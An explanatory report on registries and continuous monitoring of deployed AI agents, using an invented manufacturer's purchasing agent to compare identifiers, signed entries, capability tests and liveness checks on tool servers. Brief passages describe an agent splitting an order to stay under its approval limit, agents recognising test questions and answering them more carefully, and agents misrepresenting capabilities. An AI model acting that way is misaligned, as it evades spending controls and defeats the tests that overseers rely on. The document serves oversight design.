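# Keeping track of deployed AI agents: registries and continuous monitoring

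## What has to be tracked, and two ways to track it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools or other agents. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each reply, an agent runs in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action until it finishes or someone stops it. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) describes companies with dozens of specialised agents, for tasks such as order handling or document processing, that different teams have built on different software frameworks. Such companies need to know which agents are running and what they are doing, as do regulators and the platforms that host agents.

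There are two basic ways to track deployed agents. A registry is a maintained list of agents, or of the tools they use, with an entry for each. Continuous monitoring is repeated or constant observation of agents as they run. Both address an old problem, which is that anyone who delegates work tends to know less about it than whoever carries it out. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies the economics and law of human agents to AI agents, and warns that ordinary monitoring may fail because of the speed and scale at which they act.

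### A small network

Marlow Pumps is an invented manufacturer with a network of agents small enough to follow by hand. Its purchasing agent monitors the stock of parts. When bearings run low, the agent asks the sales agent of a supplier, Tessel, for a quote. It then starts eight helpers, short-lived agents that each look up one competing offer, report back and shut down after about ninety seconds. If Tessel's price compares well with the other offers, the purchasing agent places the order through a payment tool. A person has to approve orders above €5,000.

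The agents in this example are hard to count. Marlow bought one purchasing product but runs a separate copy at each of four factories. Each running copy of an agent is called an instance and has its own task, memory and credentials. Every helper is also an instance, so Marlow runs hundreds of instances on a busy day. Tessel's sales agent belongs to another company, and Marlow sees only the messages that pass between the two companies. The payment tool isn't an agent, because it only carries out the calls it receives and doesn't pursue a goal. Marlow connects it through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

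Instances matter because copies of the same underlying system can have different tools and can behave differently depending on their prompts, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends identifiers fine enough to tell instances apart. If one of Marlow's helpers leaks a confidential price, an investigator who learns only that "the purchasing agent" did it can't tell which helper was responsible.

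### Four questions

Marlow needs to know which agents exist, what each can do (its capabilities), what each may do (its permissions) and what each is doing (its behaviour). These are easy to confuse. Suppose the purchasing agent's payment credential has no limit, so it can spend €50,000, but it is only permitted to place orders of up to €5,000. It then places two orders of €4,900 for the same bearings. Nobody would discover the split order from a list of the agent's capabilities or permissions.

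Of the things to track, permissions suit a registry best. A person decides an agent's limits, such as how much it may spend, and recording that decision largely establishes it. Watching the agent for a year would show only what it spent. But enforcing the limit depends on credentials and access rules that may sit outside the registry entry. Many agents have an Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's skills, endpoint (the network address where others reach it) and login method under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. According to Storyteq's *Agent contract specification*, a software vendor's guide for agent developers, the card doesn't describe the tools an agent may call or the permissions it holds, and a separate key controls tool access on that vendor's platform.

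Owners can declare capabilities too. An A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed address on its own web domain, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, and other agents can also get cards from a registry. According to Google Cloud's documentation page *JSON schemas*, Google's registry compares an uploaded card with the public A2A specification before indexing it. This checks the file's format, but someone still has to ask Tessel's agent for a quote to learn whether it can quote for bearings.

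A registry is only a partial record of which agents exist. An entry shows that somebody once registered an agent, but that agent may have stopped running since, and agents that nobody registered don't appear at all. A declared record also can't show how an agent behaves, because the behaviour comes after the declaration.

### Declared facts and observed facts

In a fixed registry, a person or an agent declares a fact, and it stays unchanged until somebody submits an update. Continuous monitoring gets facts by watching running agents, through probes, logs or inspection of their actions, and updates them with each new observation. In computer security, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "continuous" to mean often enough to support decisions about risk, according to a note in its *information security continuous monitoring (ISCM)* entry. By that definition, checking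 a payment agent every second and a meeting-room agent every day could both qualify.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is close to a pure case of the fixed kind. It records 45 facts about each of 30 agent products, with a cutoff for inclusion of 31 December 2025. The information came from public documents and correspondence with developers, without experimental testing, and anyone who spots an error can submit a correction form. The index describes the products well, but it doesn't cover how many instances of each are running or what those instances are doing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act, under which companies can generally meet their duty to update documents through periodic reports. The article argues for ongoing visibility into how agents behave in practice.

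Many designs combine the two methods. The simplest is the sweep, in which facts begin as declarations and an observer rechecks every entry on a schedule, confirming or correcting it. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, likens a one-off audit to a photograph; a sweep repeats the audit at intervals. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), a design for Amazon's cloud, mixes the methods more thoroughly. A scheduled rule checks when each agent was last evaluated and starts a new evaluation if the date is too old. Software also scores a sample of the agent's live traffic and writes the scores into its registry entry, so the entry holds monitoring data too.

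The protocol that Gosmar and colleagues propose works much like a lease, a registration that expires unless the agent renews it. Each agent registers with a status server and declares how often it will send a heartbeat, a short message that shows it is running. When the heartbeats stop, the server marks the agent unreachable. The design relies on missing heartbeats because a crashed agent cannot report its own crash. A hijacked agent is harder to detect because it can keep sending heartbeats, so the protocol also lets operators and guardrails (programs that check or restrict agents) set a status that overrides the agent's own report. The proposal is a first draft that no standards body has reviewed.

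Scanners can also fill a registry by observation, without anyone registering anything. In the *AgentPulse* (2026) registry, software searches a catalogue of AI models and a list of trending code repositories every six hours and filters the results. People then verify who provides each agent. A scanner can only find what is in the sources it searches, and these hold public products, so Marlow's helpers would never appear.

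### The three measures of Chan and colleagues

Chan and colleagues gave an early statement of the whole problem in 2024. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom certain AI agents are used, and assessed three kinds of measure that could provide it: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier marks an action as the work of an AI agent. Its designer has to decide which outputs carry it (every email, or only payments), who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular instance or only shows that some agent was involved. The identifier can come with further information, such as the instance's tools, permissions and goal, its user, and test results for the underlying system. Chan and colleagues call this bundle an agent card, not to be confused with the A2A file of the same name, which holds much less. Without identifiers,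 nobody can match an action to a registry entry, so the registry can't be used for investigations.

Real-time monitoring checks agents' activity as it happens, so that the deployer (the company that operates the agent and serves it to users) can step in. In practice it must be automated to keep pace with the agents, and it suits clear rules such as spending caps or forbidden tools. It needn't store anything; Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes harmful chat messages without keeping the conversation. Some problems show up only when activity is compared across agents, such as possible collusion when several raise prices in step.

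Activity logs are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs, used to work out afterwards what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) later specified logs for each component of the agent, with timestamps and session identifiers, kept in full for a default period and for longer if an investigation needs them. Monitoring and logging can use some of the same tools. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) notes that automated scanners can look for patterns while a system runs or in its logs afterwards.

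The scheme relies heavily on deployers, who already see their agents' inputs and outputs, so it is weaker when no deployer sits between the user and the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines can avoid it. Cloud companies might notice very large deployments, and tool providers could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent can also bypass the programming interface and click through a website as a person would. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created another one. The scheme also poses a privacy risk, because a full record of what an agent does for someone can amount to a record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues did not recommend adopting it immediately.

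*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of keeping audit trails coherent across organisations to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates work among agents. But there may be no such operator when one company's agent calls another's directly, as with Marlow and Tessel.

Public documentation showed little adoption of these measures by the end of 2025. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven published stable technical identification (a fixed browser signature and a range of internet addresses). Six openly presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests cryptographically. Twelve offered no usage monitoring,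 or only a notice once the user hit a rate limit. These counts are based on public documentation, so they miss any internal logging that a company doesn't disclose.

### Judging a tracking system

Suppose Marlow's registry has 60 entries. An engineer checks them all and finds that 45 of the listed agents are still running, while 90 agents are running across the whole network. Coverage, the share of running agents that the tracking system has recorded, is 45/90, or 50%. The share of entries that are live is 45/60, or 75%. Deleting the 15 dead entries would raise the live share to 100% but leave coverage at 50%.

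Coverage is the much harder figure to get. Anyone with access can count the registry's entries, but the denominator, 90, has to come from outside the registry. In a real network nobody knows that number for certain, so the accuracy of a coverage figure depends on how thorough the search for agents was. Coverage also depends on what is counted. If Marlow counts every instance that ran during the day, the denominator grows by several hundred unregistered helpers and coverage falls to a fraction of what it was.

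Age of information is the time since a fact was last confirmed. With a sweep every 30 days, an entry's age rises from zero to 30 days and averages 15. Old information may still be correct. Bharti followed the official MCP registry for 89 days and found that 11.9% of servers' entries changed within 30 days, so a month-old copy of an entry would usually still match. The figure covers only changes to the published entries, though, and a tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same.

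Time to detection is the delay between an event and the moment the tracking system picks it up. For a condition that lasts, such as a crash, checking at intervals of *T* gives an average delay of *T*/2. Brief events can be missed altogether. A helper that runs for a time *d*, shorter than *T*, has a *d*/*T* chance of being running when a check happens. An hourly check would therefore catch about one in forty helpers that run for ninety seconds (90/3,600). Gosmar and colleagues give changes missed between checks as one reason for having agents report each change of state themselves.

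*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured false alarms, or warnings about problems that aren't there, for a scanner that searches the source code of MCP servers for security weaknesses. Kraishan checked 294 warnings by hand and judged 165 of them real, a precision of 0.56. Precision ranged from 0.93 for software dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, which depends on how the program later uses a piece of text. The sample took 42 warnings from each of seven classes and so overweights the difficult ones; weighting each class by the number of servers it affected gives about 0.68. Precision doesn't account for problems the scanner misses, so it needs a count of misses beside it. Kraishan found real problems in 2 of 120 files that had drawn no warning.

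### Tool servers as evidence about agents

Outsiders can't count Marlow's agents, but anyone can download the official MCP registry. Kraishan did so in August 2026 and got 21,643 servers with 72,606 version records, enough to measure how a large registry changes over time. Like agent entries, server entries have a name, a description and often an address, and their owners can neglect them. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products they studied support MCP, while six support A2A, so an error in a server's entry can also mislead people about what an agent can do.

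Unlike an agent, a server only provides tools. According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), MCP concerns what an agent can do, while A2A concerns which agent handles a task. A server waits for calls, has no task of its own and starts no helpers. Findings about neglected entries probably carry over to agents, since it is people who neglect them. Findings about coverage mostly don't, because makers put servers in a public registry so that strangers will find them, and Marlow has no such reason to list its purchasing agent. The server figures probably understate how fast agents change, since an agent can change with its model, its prompt or any of its tools, and some instances last only ninety seconds. The registry also doesn't help with tracking behaviour. Kraishan reports that its entries contain no tool definitions, so a change in what a tool does doesn't show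 up there.

Some public registries on blockchains list agents themselves. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard under which each agent gets a transferable token as its identity and then publishes its capabilities and endpoints. The objection about tool servers doesn't apply here, but a token doesn't prove that a working agent is behind it.

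## Building a registry: what to record, how to verify it and who keeps it

A reader can check only some of the statements in an agent's registry entry. The entry for the copy of the purchasing agent at Marlow's second factory is an example.

### Registering one agent

Marlow begins by giving each of the agent's four factory copies its own identifier. Putting the company's web domain in the name prevents clashes with other companies' agents. Such a name can stay the same through every update. A hash, a digital fingerprint computed from the entry's text, changes whenever anyone edits a character. The draft specification *Agent Directory Service* (Muscariello and Polic, 2026) rules out the changing hash as a lasting identifier. A registry can store both, so that people can use the name to find the agent and the hash to show which version of the entry they read.

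This procedure doesn't work for the helpers that run for ninety seconds, because nobody could review each one before it shut down. Marlow can instead write in the purchasing agent's entry that the agent may start up to eight helpers, and have software give each helper an identifier when it starts. The helpers then appear in logs but have no entries of their own.

The entry then lists an owner, preferably someone with the authority to switch the agent off. A job title may work better than a name because people leave. The entry also includes the underlying AI model, the version of the agent's own software and instructions, the endpoint, the tools, the permissions, and the dates of the last and next reviews.

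*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry with more detailed entries. Each would list the inputs and outputs of the agent's capabilities, the software and data it depends on, and its access to networks, files and tools. Software could then flag an agent that requests more access than its job requires. The paper compares this to Android, where an app declares the permissions it requests. The comparison is limited, because Android can also block an app that exceeds its permissions.

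Marlow signs the entry, then publishes it where the people and agents who need it can look it up. To sign it, software computes the entry's hash and combines it with a private key that only Marlow holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the resulting signature. If somebody later raises the spending limit in the entry, the hash changes and the check fails.

Here is a short version of the entry as Tessel, an outsider, would see it.

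| Field | Content | Proved or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | example.marlow/purchasing-2 | Proved that the publisher controls the domain |
| Owner | Head of purchasing | Claimed |
| Model and version | Model M, June 2026; agent version 3.2 | Claimed |
| Endpoint | agents.marlow.example/purchasing-2 | Domain proved; a working agent at that address only claimed |
| Tools | Stock database, supplier messages, payment server | Claimed |
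| Permissions | Orders up to €5,000 without approval; up to eight helpers | Claimed |
| Review | Last 1 September 2026; next 1 March 2027 | Claimed |
| Signature | Made with Marlow's key | Proved that the text hasn't changed since signing |

Marlow can verify the entry better than Tessel can. For instance, its payment system could copy the credential's actual limit into the entry, and the reviewer could sign the review separately. Tessel would still have to trust Marlow for most of the rows.

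### What five designs verify

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five approaches to recording agents and tools. The five approaches differ mostly in what somebody checks before a reader relies on an entry.

The official MCP Registry, which lists tool servers, checks whether a publisher may use a given name. A developer who logs in through the code-sharing site GitHub can publish under names that begin with their GitHub account name. A company that wants its own domain in the name first creates a public key and a private key. It puts the public key in the domain's DNS record, a part of the internet's address system that the domain's owner controls, or in a file on its website. At login, the company's software signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks that signature against the public key.

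A GitHub login proves less than a domain does, because anyone can open an account with a name that resembles Tessel's. Even when accounts are genuine, a registry must decide who may speak for an organisation. The Model Context Protocol project used to let any member of a GitHub organisation publish under the organisation's name, so any member could overwrite its entries. Now only the organisation's owners can publish under its name.

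According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, each entry points to a package or a network address and doesn't hold the server's code. The registry leaves security scans to the sites that host the packages and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. It has been in preview since September 2025, when Model Context Protocol (2025) warned of breaking changes, and its maintainers warn that they may have to reset the data.

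Owners publish their A2A Agent Cards on their own domains, so the web's ordinary encryption certificates show which domain a card came from. The 2025 comparison described the card as plain text with no signature of its own and no expiry date, and readers could learn of a change only by fetching it again. Version 0.3 of the protocol, released in July 2025, added an optional signature. With a signature, a reader who gets a card through a registry or another agent can check it without going back to the owner's website.

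AGNTCY, an open-source project with contributors from Cisco, names each record by its hash. Suppose Marlow wants an agent that quotes for parts. Its software looks up which record hashes are filed under that skill, then which computers store those records. Both lookups use a distributed hash table, which is a lookup table split across many computers. Marlow's software then downloads the record and computes its hash. If the result matches the name, nobody has altered the record on the way, even if the computer that supplied it is untrustworthy.

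The hash alone doesn't establish a publisher's identity or trustworthiness, as Muscariello and Polic acknowledge. To identify the publisher, AGNTCY adds signatures through Sigstore, a system for signing software. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft, and receives a signing certificate that lasts only a few minutes. Publishers don't have to guard a long-lived key, but the signature's security depends on the account's. Muscariello and Polic's specification is a working draft from November 2026, not an internet standard.

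Microsoft Entra Agent ID automatically lists agents built in Copilot Studio or Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft products, in the customer's identity directory. Administrators can then manage them with the same tools they use for staff accounts. People tend to forget to register agents, and this removes that step for agents built on those products. The platform can confirm that it created each agent, but not that the agent is still useful or that its owner still works for the customer. Singh and colleagues put off a fuller assessment because Microsoft had not yet published enough technical documentation.

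The NANDA Index, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to develop, holds a signed pointer of at most 120 bytes to each agent's details. The details, called AgentFacts, are stored elsewhere and can change without an update to the index. They consist of credentials, each signed by whoever vouches for the claim, so an auditor could sign a statement about Tessel's security while Tessel signs its own endpoint. Many credentials last less than five minutes, and an issuer can withdraw one earlier through a status list that readers check. An agent can also offer a private address for its details, which makes it harder for outsiders to see who is looking it up.

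| Design | Who supplies the entry | What someone can verify | What remains a claim | Date of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | The server's developer | Control of a GitHub account or domain | What the server does and whether it is safe | 2026 (in preview) |
| A2A Agent Card | The agent's owner | The domain that served the card; the signer, if signed | Skills and availability | 2025 |
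| AGNTCY | The publisher | Unchanged text; the account that signed it | Skills, costs and performance | November 2026 (draft) |
| Entra Agent ID | Microsoft's platform | Creation on the platform; the customer's account | Purpose and the quality of its work | 2025 |
| NANDA AgentFacts | The owner and outside issuers | Who signed each credential and whether it is still valid | Whether the issuer was right | 2025 |

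The comparison's preference for distributed designs calls for some caution. People who build AGNTCY and NANDA helped write it, and its ratings are based on the designs' specifications, not on measurements of them in use. Its figure of under one second for withdrawing a NANDA credential is what the design should achieve. Someone who checks the status list hourly could learn of a withdrawal up to an hour late.

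### The Agent Name Service

*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposes a directory that works across protocols and checks more at registration than most of the five designs do. It is modelled on DNS, which turns website names into network addresses. An agent's name gives its protocol, identifier, capability, provider and version, in that order, followed by an optional label. Marlow's agent might be named `a2a://purchaser.PartsOrdering.MarlowPumps.v3.2.factory2`.

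A registration authority and a certificate authority handle registration. The registration authority checks the applicant's identity and information against the registry's rules, and a person may review the application. If the application passes, the registration authority asks the certificate authority for a certificate that ties the agent's public key to its name. The registry stores both the certificate and the entry. Agents must renew before the certificate expires, and revoking the certificate after a key leaks undoes the work of both authorities.

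When Marlow's agent looks up Tessel's, the service finds the matching entries, picks a compatible version, and checks the signature and the certificate before returning an endpoint. Marlow's software may store the answer for a recommended five minutes to avoid repeated lookups. As a result, it could still contact an agent for up to five minutes after Tessel withdraws it.

Because the name includes the version, it changes with every new version, and following the same agent over time requires a link between the names for versions 3.2 and 3.3. Somebody also has to decide who may use "MarlowPumps" and what the capability "PartsOrdering" means. Huang and colleagues suggest a body like ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, but leave its rules for later.

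The most unusual part of the proposal is that the registry tests whether agents can do what they claim. If an agent claims to classify the mood of a text with a certain accuracy, for example, the registry sends it a text whose mood is already known and checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the registry asks more questions and may revoke the agent's registration. It can repeat the test on a schedule or after a change to the agent's code, and it keeps a history of the results.

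A single question is a poor test of accuracy. An agent with a claimed accuracy of 95% but an actual accuracy of 80% will still answer it correctly four times out of five. A test of 20 independent questions with a pass mark of 18 is much better at filtering out weak agents. An agent with 95% accuracy passes about 92% of the time, and one with 80% accuracy passes about 21% of the time. Repeated rounds would catch more of the weak agents but would also fail some good ones.

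Test questions also need known answers and harmless consequences. Mood classification meets both conditions, but a realistic test of Marlow's purchasing agent might buy something, because the agent's main skill is choosing a supplier and placing an order. A test with a simulated supplier avoids this but is weaker evidence of how the agent does its real job. An agent or its owner might also recognise the test questions and handle them with more care than ordinary requests, for instance by sending them to a better model. The registry should therefore make its questions look like normal traffic and change them often.

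Huang and colleagues also want agents to prove some capabilities with zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it has access to a database without showing any records. This works for facts that can be stated precisely, such as possession of a credential. Whether an agent gives good medical advice can't be stated that precisely, so the method can't replace tests of quality.

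The paper reports no trial of the service in deployment. It links to prototype code but leaves evaluating a working prototype and measuring the system's speed and scalability to future work. Pautsch and colleagues later built a small laboratory test on top of the Agent Name Service, in which one stage involved asking agents questions. They ran eight A2A agents as live services, in four pairs with overlapping skills, and wrote 24 requests that more than one agent could plausibly handle. They decided beforehand which agent was the right choice for each request.

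Searching the Agent Cards by keywords and meaning ranked the right agent first for 83% of requests and took about half a second. When the system also interviewed the leading candidates, it ranked the right agent first for 74% of requests, and each search took 101 seconds. The right agent appeared in the top three slightly more often, 99% of the time instead of 96%. The test had only 24 requests, so the drop from 83% to 74% amounts to two or three of them. That isn't good evidence that interviews make selection worse, but it doesn't support the idea that they improve it either. Pautsch and colleagues noticed that some agents misrepresented their capabilities, and they treat the interviews as a way to collect evidence rather than to improve the ranking. An interviewer can catch false claims by asking questions with known answers, since asking an agent what it can do only produces another claim.

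### What a signature proves

Suppose Tessel publishes a signed card claiming that its sales agent can quote for any bearing in Marlow's catalogue within a minute. If the signature is valid, Marlow can conclude that someone with Tessel's private key approved this exact text. If the certificate is also sound, Marlow can conclude that the key belongs to Tessel. Tessel will then find it hard to deny that it made the claim, which could matter in a contract dispute.

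A valid signature doesn't prove that the agent can quote for the bearings. Tessel's staff may have copied an old list of products or exaggerated to win business. Or the agent may have handled every bearing on the day they signed the card, then lost access to half the catalogue a week later. The signature would still be valid in each case. If a thief steals the key, the signature is no longer reliable evidence even of who made the claim.

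A signature from an outside party helps if that party knows something the owner might hide or get wrong. A test laboratory could sign a credential stating that Tessel's agent quoted correctly for 480 of 500 bearings. Marlow would then have to trust the laboratory instead of Tessel, and would still need to know which version of the agent the laboratory tested and how. A signed badge that reads only "verified" would be nearly useless, because Marlow couldn't tell from it what the signer checked.

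AgentHub proposes an evidence record for each claim, which ties the claim to one version of the agent and to the hash of its entry. The record also stores the testing method, settings and outputs so that others can rerun the test. If Tessel publishes a new version, the old evidence stays attached to the old version. This protects well against edits to the entry, but less well when Tessel's agent relies on a model that another company hosts. That company can update the model without any change to Tessel's entry, and the only way to notice is to rerun the test.

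A registry should also make clear what a listing means. Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* describes the official registry as quite permissive, with maintainers removing only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. A listing there therefore doesn't mean that a server has been checked for safety, and a careless developer with a verified name can list a server that leaks data.

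### Recording changes of status

Signatures are also a poor way to show that an agent should no longer be used, because an old signature remains after its owner changes their mind. AgentHub therefore gives every version a status: active, deprecated (still available but no longer recommended), retired or revoked. Pautsch and colleagues also mention "rotated", for agents whose keys or components have changed. AgentHub records each status change, with its time and reason, in a log that people can add to but not rewrite.

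An agent's status affects search results. If Marlow asks for a supplier's agent by name, the registry must leave out retired and revoked versions and should rank deprecated ones lower. The reason for the status helps a reader decide what to do about the agent's past work. Marlow can leave old orders alone if Tessel retired the agent because a newer one replaced it, but should review them if Tessel revoked the agent because someone stole its key.

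The AgentHub proposal doesn't settle who may revoke another party's agent, or how quickly copies of the registry must pick up the change. Abandoned agents would stay marked active if only their owners could change their status, but letting anyone change it would invite sabotage by competitors. Pautsch and colleagues planned to test how fast changes spread between copies, but had not done so when they published the proposal.

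The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry keeps its history in a simpler way. Developers can't delete a server's entry, and a published version's description can't change, so a developer who finds a mistake submits a new version. This preserves the record of what users saw, which is useful after an incident, but it also leaves old entries in place.

### Who keeps the registry

Marlow could keep its own registry. It has the access needed to check each agent's credentials, and it can make registration a condition of getting them, so that an unregistered agent can't pay anyone. Its entries can include confidential spending limits and supplier names. The MCP project recommends this approach for private servers, which its official registry doesn't accept, but the project doesn't support companies that want to run the registry's code themselves. The drawback of a private registry is that outsiders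 can't inspect it. Tessel can't tell whether Marlow registers all its agents, and a regulator would have to ask to see the registry.

A company can also keep a list of other people's tools. According to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*, developers who want to be included in GitHub's MCP registry first publish to the official MCP registry and then email GitHub. Selecting entries this way can keep out junk, but it lets one company's staff decide what its users will find.

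Cloud platforms can see the agents they host better than their customers can, and can register them without relying on anyone's memory. For a company that runs everything on one platform, this may be the cheapest way to get a fairly complete list. It works less well for Marlow if two factories use other suppliers. The platform also decides how long the service exists. Google Cloud's *Cloud API Registry release notes* marked support for MCP servers as deprecated on 30 April 2026 and set 30 July as its end date. After that date, customers could no longer use the service to list MCP servers or switch them on and off. Those who had built their records on it had three months to move them. This is a good reason to insist on an export in a standard format before relying on a platform.

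Open networks make it easier to leave a registry operator. The MCP project publishes its registry's interface specification, so marketplaces can copy the entries and other registries can use the same interface. AGNTCY goes further, because a record keeps the same hash on every computer that stores it. If one operator shuts down or refuses to list an agent, readers can get the agent's record from another operator. Singh and colleagues argue that this makes distributed registries more durable than central ones, which have a single point of failure and can lock users in.

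Revoking an agent is harder in a distributed registry. When a central registry marks an agent as revoked, everyone who checks it afterwards sees the change. Huang and colleagues point out that readers of a distributed system may see different answers for a while, in exchange for a service that survives the loss of some computers. An hour's delay may be harmless in a register of tools to browse, but not when an agent's payment key has just leaked. For such cases, keeping a central list of revoked keys alongside the distributed directory may be worth the added dependence on a central service.

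An open registry still needs someone in charge. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry began in February 2025, when the protocol's creators asked two other teams to help build it. MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and an MCP working group is now responsible for the registry's login methods, ownership of names and moderation tools. Anyone may publish, but a small group decides the rules for names and removals. Control by a few people has been a problem for software registries for years. Pautsch and colleagues note that the removal of left-pad, a trivial piece of JavaScript, from the npm registry disrupted thousands of projects that depended on it. They also cite research that found a small number of accounts in control of most npm packages.

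Public directories of any design raise privacy problems. An entry for Marlow's purchasing agent would show competitors which tools it uses. Searches can also reveal information, as when a company's sudden interest in bearing suppliers in Poland suggests that it might be planning a factory there. Huang and colleagues suggest passing searches through relays that hide who is asking, or using methods that return an entry without revealing to the registry's operator which one was requested. Both add cost and delay. A company can avoid much of the problem by publishing only what strangers need to contact an agent, and keeping the agent's permissions and owner's details in a private registry.

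Unlike the other possible keepers, a public authority can compel people to register. It can also require the same fields from everyone and punish false statements. But a detailed national register of running agents would show what companies and individuals use agents for, and an official who controlled it could stop an agent by refusing to register it. A register of products would carry less risk and be far smaller, but it would leave out individual copies.

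### What official rules require

The European Union has chosen a register of products. Article 49 of its AI Act requires providers of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, such as those that screen job applicants, to register themselves and the system in an EU database. Once this duty applies, they must register before selling the system or putting it into service. Annex VIII lists the required information: the provider's contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of its inputs and how it works, its market status, the countries where it is available, and instructions for use. Public authorities that use such a system must also register that use. The public can read most entries, but those for policing, migration and border control go in a restricted section.

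Marlow's purchasing agent falls outside these rules, since buying bearings isn't one of the listed uses. If Marlow bought an agent to screen job applicants, the vendor would register the product once, however many copies ran. The registration form doesn't include each copy's endpoint or the tools it may call. A job applicant could use the database to find out that the product exists and who is responsible for it, but not which copy rejected them or whether that copy ran with the settings the provider described.

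Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026 and updated in May, is voluntary. Its January text advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and to tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department that answers for it. It doesn't set up a public register or ask organisations to file entries with the government. A company that followed the advice for every running copy of its agents would have a more detailed record than the EU database, but it would keep that record itself and decide whether outsiders could see it.

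## Checking whether registered agents exist and respond

Tessel's registry entry can keep its valid signature and list of skills long after Tessel has switched off the sales agent. Marlow has to contact the agent to find out whether it is still running, and can learn much more from some methods of contact than from others.

### Five checks

Marlow's software can read the registry entry, look up the address in it, open a connection, complete a handshake in the right protocol, and then ask the agent to do a task. Each step takes more resources than the one before and gives stronger evidence that the agent exists and responds.

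| Check | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The entry parses | Somebody wrote a file in the right format | The agent may never have existed |
| The endpoint resolves | The domain name leads to a network address | Nothing may be running there |
| The address accepts a connection | Some program is listening | It may be an ordinary website or a hosting company's gateway |
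| The program completes the protocol handshake | It uses the protocol named in the entry | Its tools, AI model or database may be broken |
| The agent performs a declared task | It did that task once | It may fail at other tasks, or at the same one tomorrow |

Even the check that a registered agent exists fails fairly often. Some MCP registries hold only links to a server's files, and *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) warns that such entries may be incomplete if nobody vets them.

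Most studies of tool servers check only whether a server completes the handshake. The checker sends its protocol version and supported features, and an MCP server replies with its own. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) counts a candidate as a live server only after a valid reply, which filters out websites that merely look like MCP servers in a search engine.

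A handshake tests very little of the server, though, and can miss differences in how servers handle later requests. *MCPGuard* (2026) sent malformed details, such as an invalid website address, in handshakes with 32 public servers from Adobe, Google, Microsoft and others. All 32 accepted them. It then requested a resource using a malformed identifier. Of the 21 servers that handled such requests, 15 rejected the identifier, five searched for the resource and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the request.

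Many registered servers don't complete even the initial handshake. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) took a random sample of 400 active entries in the official registry, all for servers that users download and run on their own machines. Afsar tried to start each server once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. Only 195 (48.8%) completed the handshake. Of the rest, 150 never started, 53 needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages. One of the 195 offered no tools.

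Each server was tried only once, so 48.8% is a minimum for the share that could start. If all 53 servers that required credentials had worked with them, the share would be 62%. In the same test, 16 of 24 well-known servers (67%) passed, so a study that picks familiar servers will overestimate the share for the whole registry.

For the last check, Marlow could ask Tessel's agent to quote for a bearing whose price Marlow already knows, though a correct quote wouldn't show that the agent can take an order.

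### Registered identities on blockchains

Anyone can create an ERC-8004 identity token. The token can hold the address of a registration file, where the owner lists the services the agent offers. But the owner can create the token without the file and add it later or not at all.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues checked how many of these identities linked to a valid file. They collected all 173,473 registrations on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the standard's launch there to 13 May 2026. They applied every later update to find each agent's current file address, then fetched the file at the end of the period. A file counted as valid if it named the ERC-8004 format exactly.

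| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No file address | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Registered in batches | 48.3% | under 0.1% | 7.8% |

The 3%, 4% and 15% are the shares of agents whose files listed at least one service. The paper's abstract calls these "live" service endpoints, but Xiong and colleagues describe no attempt to contact them. About 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, passed the first of the five checks and named an endpoint, but nobody knows how many of those endpoints would have answered. Including services listed in files of the wrong format raises the shares only slightly, to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%.

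BNB Smart Chain has by far the most valid files, but they are weak evidence of working agents. About 81% of the identities there store the file in the blockchain entry itself, as encoded text, so anyone can retrieve it even if its owner has never run a program. Many of the files were also mass-produced from templates, and two templates accounted for 85% of the chain's agents that had a usable description.

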